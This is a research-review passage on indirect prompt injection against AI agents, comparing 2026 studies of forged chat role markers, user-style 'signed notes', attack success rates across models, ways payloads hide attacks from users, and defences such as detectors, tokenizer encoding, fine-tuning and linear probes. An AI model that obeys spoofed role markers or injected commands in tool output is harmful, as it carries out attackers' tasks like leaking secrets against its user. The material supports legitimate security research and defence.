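Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, retested single-instruction ChatInject on 949 AgentDojo cases from all four settings. They also tested the same words without markers, which makes this the closest check on the original result. The table gives attack success rates in percent with no defence.

| Model | Instruction after "TODO:" | ChatInject's words in plain text | ChatInject | Signed note from the user |
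|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.06 | 2.95 | 17.07 | 37.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.90 | 9.06 | 32.14 | 22.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.48 | 4.00 | 17.49 | 19.60 |

When the wording was held constant, forged markers made the success rate three to six times as high on all three models. This confirms the main finding of Chang and colleagues. The GPT-4o-mini result also supports transfer between models from the same company, because Lee and colleagues attacked that model with GPT-oss's template. But the signed note, which has no role markers, beat ChatInject by a wide margin on Qwen3-235B and narrowly on GPT-4o-mini.

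The rate for Qwen3-235B is far below the 54.8% in the original paper. Workspace, which Chang and colleagues left out, accounts for 560 of the 949 cases, and injections tend to succeed less often there. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if all of ChatInject's successes had come from the other three settings, the rate there would have been only about 42%. Lee and colleagues also ran the model on their own machines instead of through OpenRouter, which may have changed how the software handled the forged markers.

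The two papers also disagree about whether repeating the user's request is an effective defence. Chang and colleagues counted it as a failure on Qwen-3, but in Lee and colleagues' tests it cut ChatInject's success rate to 1.79% on Qwen3-235B and 2.95% on Llama-3.3-70B. It barely affected the signed note, which still succeeded 34.25% of the time on Qwen3-235B. A likely reason is that ChatInject tells the model to drop the user's request, which the repetition restores, whereas the note asks for an extra task that is compatible with the request.

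The warning and the delimiters helped less, especially on Llama-3.3-70B, where ChatInject still succeeded 31.30% of the time with the warning and 27.61% with the delimiters. ProtectAI's detector reduced the success rate to 0.00% on Qwen3-235B and 0.74% on Llama-3.3-70B. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's request before the agent makes the call, reduced it to 2.21% on Qwen3-235B and 5.37% on Llama-3.3-70B.

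Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether users could notice an attack from the agent's final reply. They had GPT-4o judge the replies and found that the reply usually reveals a successful ChatInject attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, ChatInject succeeded in 32.14% of cases, but it succeeded without the reply revealing it in only 2.63%. The agent tends to stop after the attacker's task and report what it has done, as it did in the banking example. This is weak protection, since the user learns of the action only after it has happened. It is also easy to remove, because a short addition to the payload raised the 2.63% figure to 26.34%.

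## 2026: why models obey forged role markers, and defences built on the answer

Forged role markers may work for one of three reasons. The software may convert a forged marker into the reserved token that marks real message boundaries. The marker's visible text may be enough, even when it is encoded as ordinary tokens. Or the model may respond mainly to the style of the message, which reads like something a user would write. Which explanation is right affects the choice of defence, because software can stop web page text from becoming reserved tokens but can't stop an attacker from writing like a user.

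The ChatInject paper offers two clues about why models obey forged role markers. First, forged markers raised Qwen-3's attention to the attacker's instruction (the weight it gives those tokens when computing the next one) from 47.4% to 54.5%. Second, markers spelled with lookalike characters worked no better than plain text. But the lookalikes changed both the text and the tokens, and Chang and colleagues used hosted models, so they couldn't see which tokens the models received.

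### Visible text or writing style

In February 2026, Deng and colleagues tested whether their Phantom attack depends on reserved tokens or on the text of the role markers. They took cases in which Phantom succeeded against Qwen3-8B and a plain-text injection failed, then split each role marker into single characters so that the model received the same text without the reserved tokens. The probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets cut the probability to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax and not on particular reserved tokens.

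Their measurements also suggest that the amount of attention the attacker's text draws may be an unreliable clue to whether the attack will succeed. Splitting the markers cut that attention by more than 40%, but the attack still worked. Removing the brackets left about the same amount of attention, but the attack failed. Comparing attention to the attacker's text with attention to the user's request was more informative, since the attack was nearly certain to succeed only when the attacker's text drew more.

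In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (March 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argued that models infer roles mainly from style. They measured this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token). To train the probes, they took passages from the web and made five versions of each, wrapped in the genuine markers for the system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool role. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. For any token, a probe then gives the probability of each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness".

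In their main experiment, they took users' messages from 200 real conversations, placed them inside tool markers, as in an indirect injection, and measured Userness in four open models. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to about zero if the models relied on the markers. Text that sounded like a user had nearly the same internal effect as a real user marker, even inside tool markers.

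They then ran 1,000 attacks on an agent summarising web pages. Each page contained the same command to upload a file of secrets, surrounded by one of 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user, and others used role markers from other models. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. In a companion article, Ye and colleagues report that writing "User:" before the command raised its Userness.

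This is good evidence that the perceived role affects whether a model obeys. It helps explain why the signed note from the user, which has no markers, worked so well in retests of ChatInject. However, style can't explain the original ChatInject result, because the plain-text injection and single-instruction ChatInject contain the same words. Ye and colleagues' theory is consistent with that result if a forged marker is another written cue, like "User:". But their agent test used markers from other models, so it provides little evidence about what a target's own reserved tokens would add.

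### The same text with different tokens

*Same Bytes, Different Authority*, from September 2026, measured that addition. The researchers ran open models on their own machines and chose the token ids themselves, so they could send a forged marker as one reserved token or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. This setup is realistic for anyone who runs an open model. The paper reports that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes the reserved token to the model by default when a tool's output contains the marker's text.

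Splitting the markers lengthened the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, which could have disturbed the model by itself. The researchers therefore built a control that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output, until the token counts matched. They defined the identity gap as

identity gap = success rate with reserved tokens − success rate with ordinary tokens,

where both prompts have the same text and the same number of tokens.

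For Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time when the forged markers used reserved tokens and 39.7% when they used ordinary ones. The markers with ordinary tokens did worse than an injection with its roles labelled in plain words, which succeeded 51.6% of the time. Removing the extra tokens made almost no difference, with the attack succeeding 98.2% of the time without them.

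The table gives success rates in percent, each an average over repeated runs on 400 cases. The gaps come from unrounded rates.

| Model | Attack type | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
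| | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |

The reserved tokens accounted for most of the attack's effectiveness on three of the four model families. But on Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the visible text, and ordinary tokens that spelled out the markers worked nearly as well as the reserved tokens.

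Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it seems to need this reasoning to interpret a marker that lacks its reserved token. With reasoning turned off, the attack's success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8% on direct-harm cases, and the gap between reserved and ordinary tokens widened to 49.8 points. The gap also varied with the forged text. It ranged from about zero to 19 points across three versions of the payload on Qwen3-8B, compared with 55 to 62 on Llama-3.1.

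Deng and colleagues had used the same Qwen model and found no effect. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* attributes their result to a ceiling effect. They had selected cases in which the attack already worked and measured the probability of the attacker's tool call, which was so close to 100% that it had almost no room to fall. When the September researchers repeated this measurement, the probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when they let the model write its whole reply, splitting the markers into characters lowered the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points. The repeated measurement also forced the model to begin a tool call, so it couldn't count replies without one. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7% in the same measurement.

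Another experiment traced the effect to the learned vector at each marker's position by replacing only that vector and leaving every token in place. On Llama-3.1, using the vector of a different reserved token kept the success rate at 96.1%, while averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker gave 58.4%. A forged marker's effect therefore depends on the vector the model receives, but not on one particular token id.

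Models probably acquire this preference when developers train them to chat. The researchers compared three models before and after that training. One model initially showed no preference and the other two favoured the ordinary tokens, but all three favoured the reserved tokens after training. During chat training, reserved tokens appear only at real message boundaries, so a model can learn to treat one as the start of a new message.

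The gap also appeared on AgentDojo's full tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. For Llama-3.1 in the banking setting, ordinary tokens cut the attack success rate from 22.5% to 6.7%.

### Forged markers on closed models

Despite these results, Edelman and colleagues found in October 2026 that an attack can still work without reserved tokens. They tested six closed models with forged markers that arrive as ordinary text and an invented conversation in which the user appears to ask for the attacker's task. They tested each model on over 100 random pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's Workspace setting. As a control, they had the real user ask for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the user's original task.

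| Model | Followed when injected (%) | Followed when the user asked (%) | Injected rate as a share of the user's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2 | 46.9 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7 | 66.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2 | 65.5 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 63.1 |

The last column divides the share of injected requests a model carried out by the share it carried out when the same requests came from the user. This ratio, unlike an attack success rate, shows how nearly the forgery matched a real user's authority. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the injected requests and only 28.6% of the same requests from the user, since many were plainly malicious. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error and doesn't mean that Opus 5 obeys attackers more readily than users.

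Edelman and colleagues also gave the attacker more freedom than AgentDojo normally does by inserting the injected text into the tool's output exactly as written. AgentDojo's usual format alters some characters, which can spoil a forgery. With that format restored, the attack still reached 86.6% of the user's rate on GPT-5.4 but failed on Opus 5. In JSON, another common data format, it reached 82.6% on GPT-5.4 and 83.6% on Opus 5. An agent's resistance can therefore depend on how its tools format their output.

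A public competition produced much lower success rates, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The rates count every attempt, including failed drafts that participants went on to improve, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. However, participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Edelman and colleagues instead measured how well a prepared forgery stands in for the user.

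The competition suggests that attacks using forged structure transfer well between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on a range of models. Attacks that used fake syntax and delimiters, or fake user and assistant messages, were among the most transferable, with success rates of around 30%. Language models sorted the attacks into these categories, and the categories overlap, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a forged marker.

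Edelman and colleagues tested which cues matter to current models by giving them conversations and asking whether a quoted passage came from a tool. In one version, the passage's content suggested the wrong role, without fake markers. In the other, fake markers surrounded random web text, so the content gave no clue. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't give a reliable ranking. They do make it unlikely that style or structure alone explains role spoofing in every model. An attack that combines both can work on models that rely on either.

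### Changing how software encodes untrusted text

Anyone who runs an open model can use the Hugging Face setting that encodes reserved tokens as ordinary text. This removes the advantage that *Same Bytes, Different Authority* measured, but only for tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Many models declare their role markers this way but not the tokens that enclose tool calls and tool results. The researchers examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting missed these tool tokens. Forgeries built only from the missed tokens were weaker than forged system messages, but still had identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points.

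The researchers wrote an encoder that prevents this by processing trusted and untrusted text separately, so that no reserved token can come from the untrusted part. It left 545 ordinary AgentDojo tool outputs unchanged, and agents completed about as many user tasks with it as without it. However, an attacker who adapts to the defence can regain much of the lost success rate, coming within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended rate on direct-harm cases. The encoder also does not stop a message that merely sounds like the user.

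### Training models to recognise forgeries

Developers can train a model on examples of role spoofing, but what it learns may not carry over to other types of injection. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who wrote a passage, one on injections with misleading content and the other on injections with fake markers. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on types of injection it had not seen in training.

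| Test | Original model (%) | Trained on misleading content (%) | Trained on fake markers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Misleading content | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 |

Each copy learned to handle the kind of attack it was trained on, with little or no benefit against the other. Edelman and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch, and its behaviour suggests why. After ordinary chat training, it identified roles from content. Further training against misleading content taught it to use markers instead, but it trusted fake markers as much as real ones. Neither stage included fake markers, so a rule that trusted both kinds fitted the training data as well as the correct rule. The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of attack together,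 but that leaves open whether the model has learned the correct rule or only to recognise more forgeries.

Ye and colleagues raise a related concern about forged reasoning, in which an attacker imitates the model's private thoughts. In their companion article, they write that leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, but seem to do so by distrusting text that resembles their own reasoning. If so, the defence could make a model doubt its real reasoning too.

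### Probing for the wrong role

The software that runs an agent always has a record of which text came from a tool. Edelman and colleagues' detector compares this record with the role that the model has internally assigned to each token, and raises an alarm if part of a tool's output registers as any other role.

In a test on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, asking the model who wrote a passage exposed every injection. But when the injected text also told the model to attribute everything to a tool, asking exposed none of the injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen. Linear probes caught all of them on both models.

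Edelman and colleagues trained these probes on artificial conversations with real role markers and random tokens as content. The probes learned to tell tool output from user and assistant messages, using activations from every layer of the model. Because the content was random, the probes could not rely on style. They also could not memorise what known injections look like, because the training data contained no attacks. Probes trained on single messages, like those of Ye and colleagues, were worse detectors, even after Edelman and colleagues picked the best of over 100 versions. Probes trained on examples of injections also did worse.

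In the main test, a tool output's score was that of its highest-scoring token, so an attacker couldn't hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. The attacks came from AgentDojo and a set of simpler tasks, and included only those that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries. On both models, the probes could catch over 99% of these attacks with no false alarms. The harmless set contained about 2,150 conversations, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which could be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

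The probes detect only role spoofing. If a model recognises that an instruction came from a tool and follows it anyway, there is no mismatch to find. The probes also need access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't add them itself, but the model's developer can. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes linear probes with a similar purpose, which detect and flag injected instructions.
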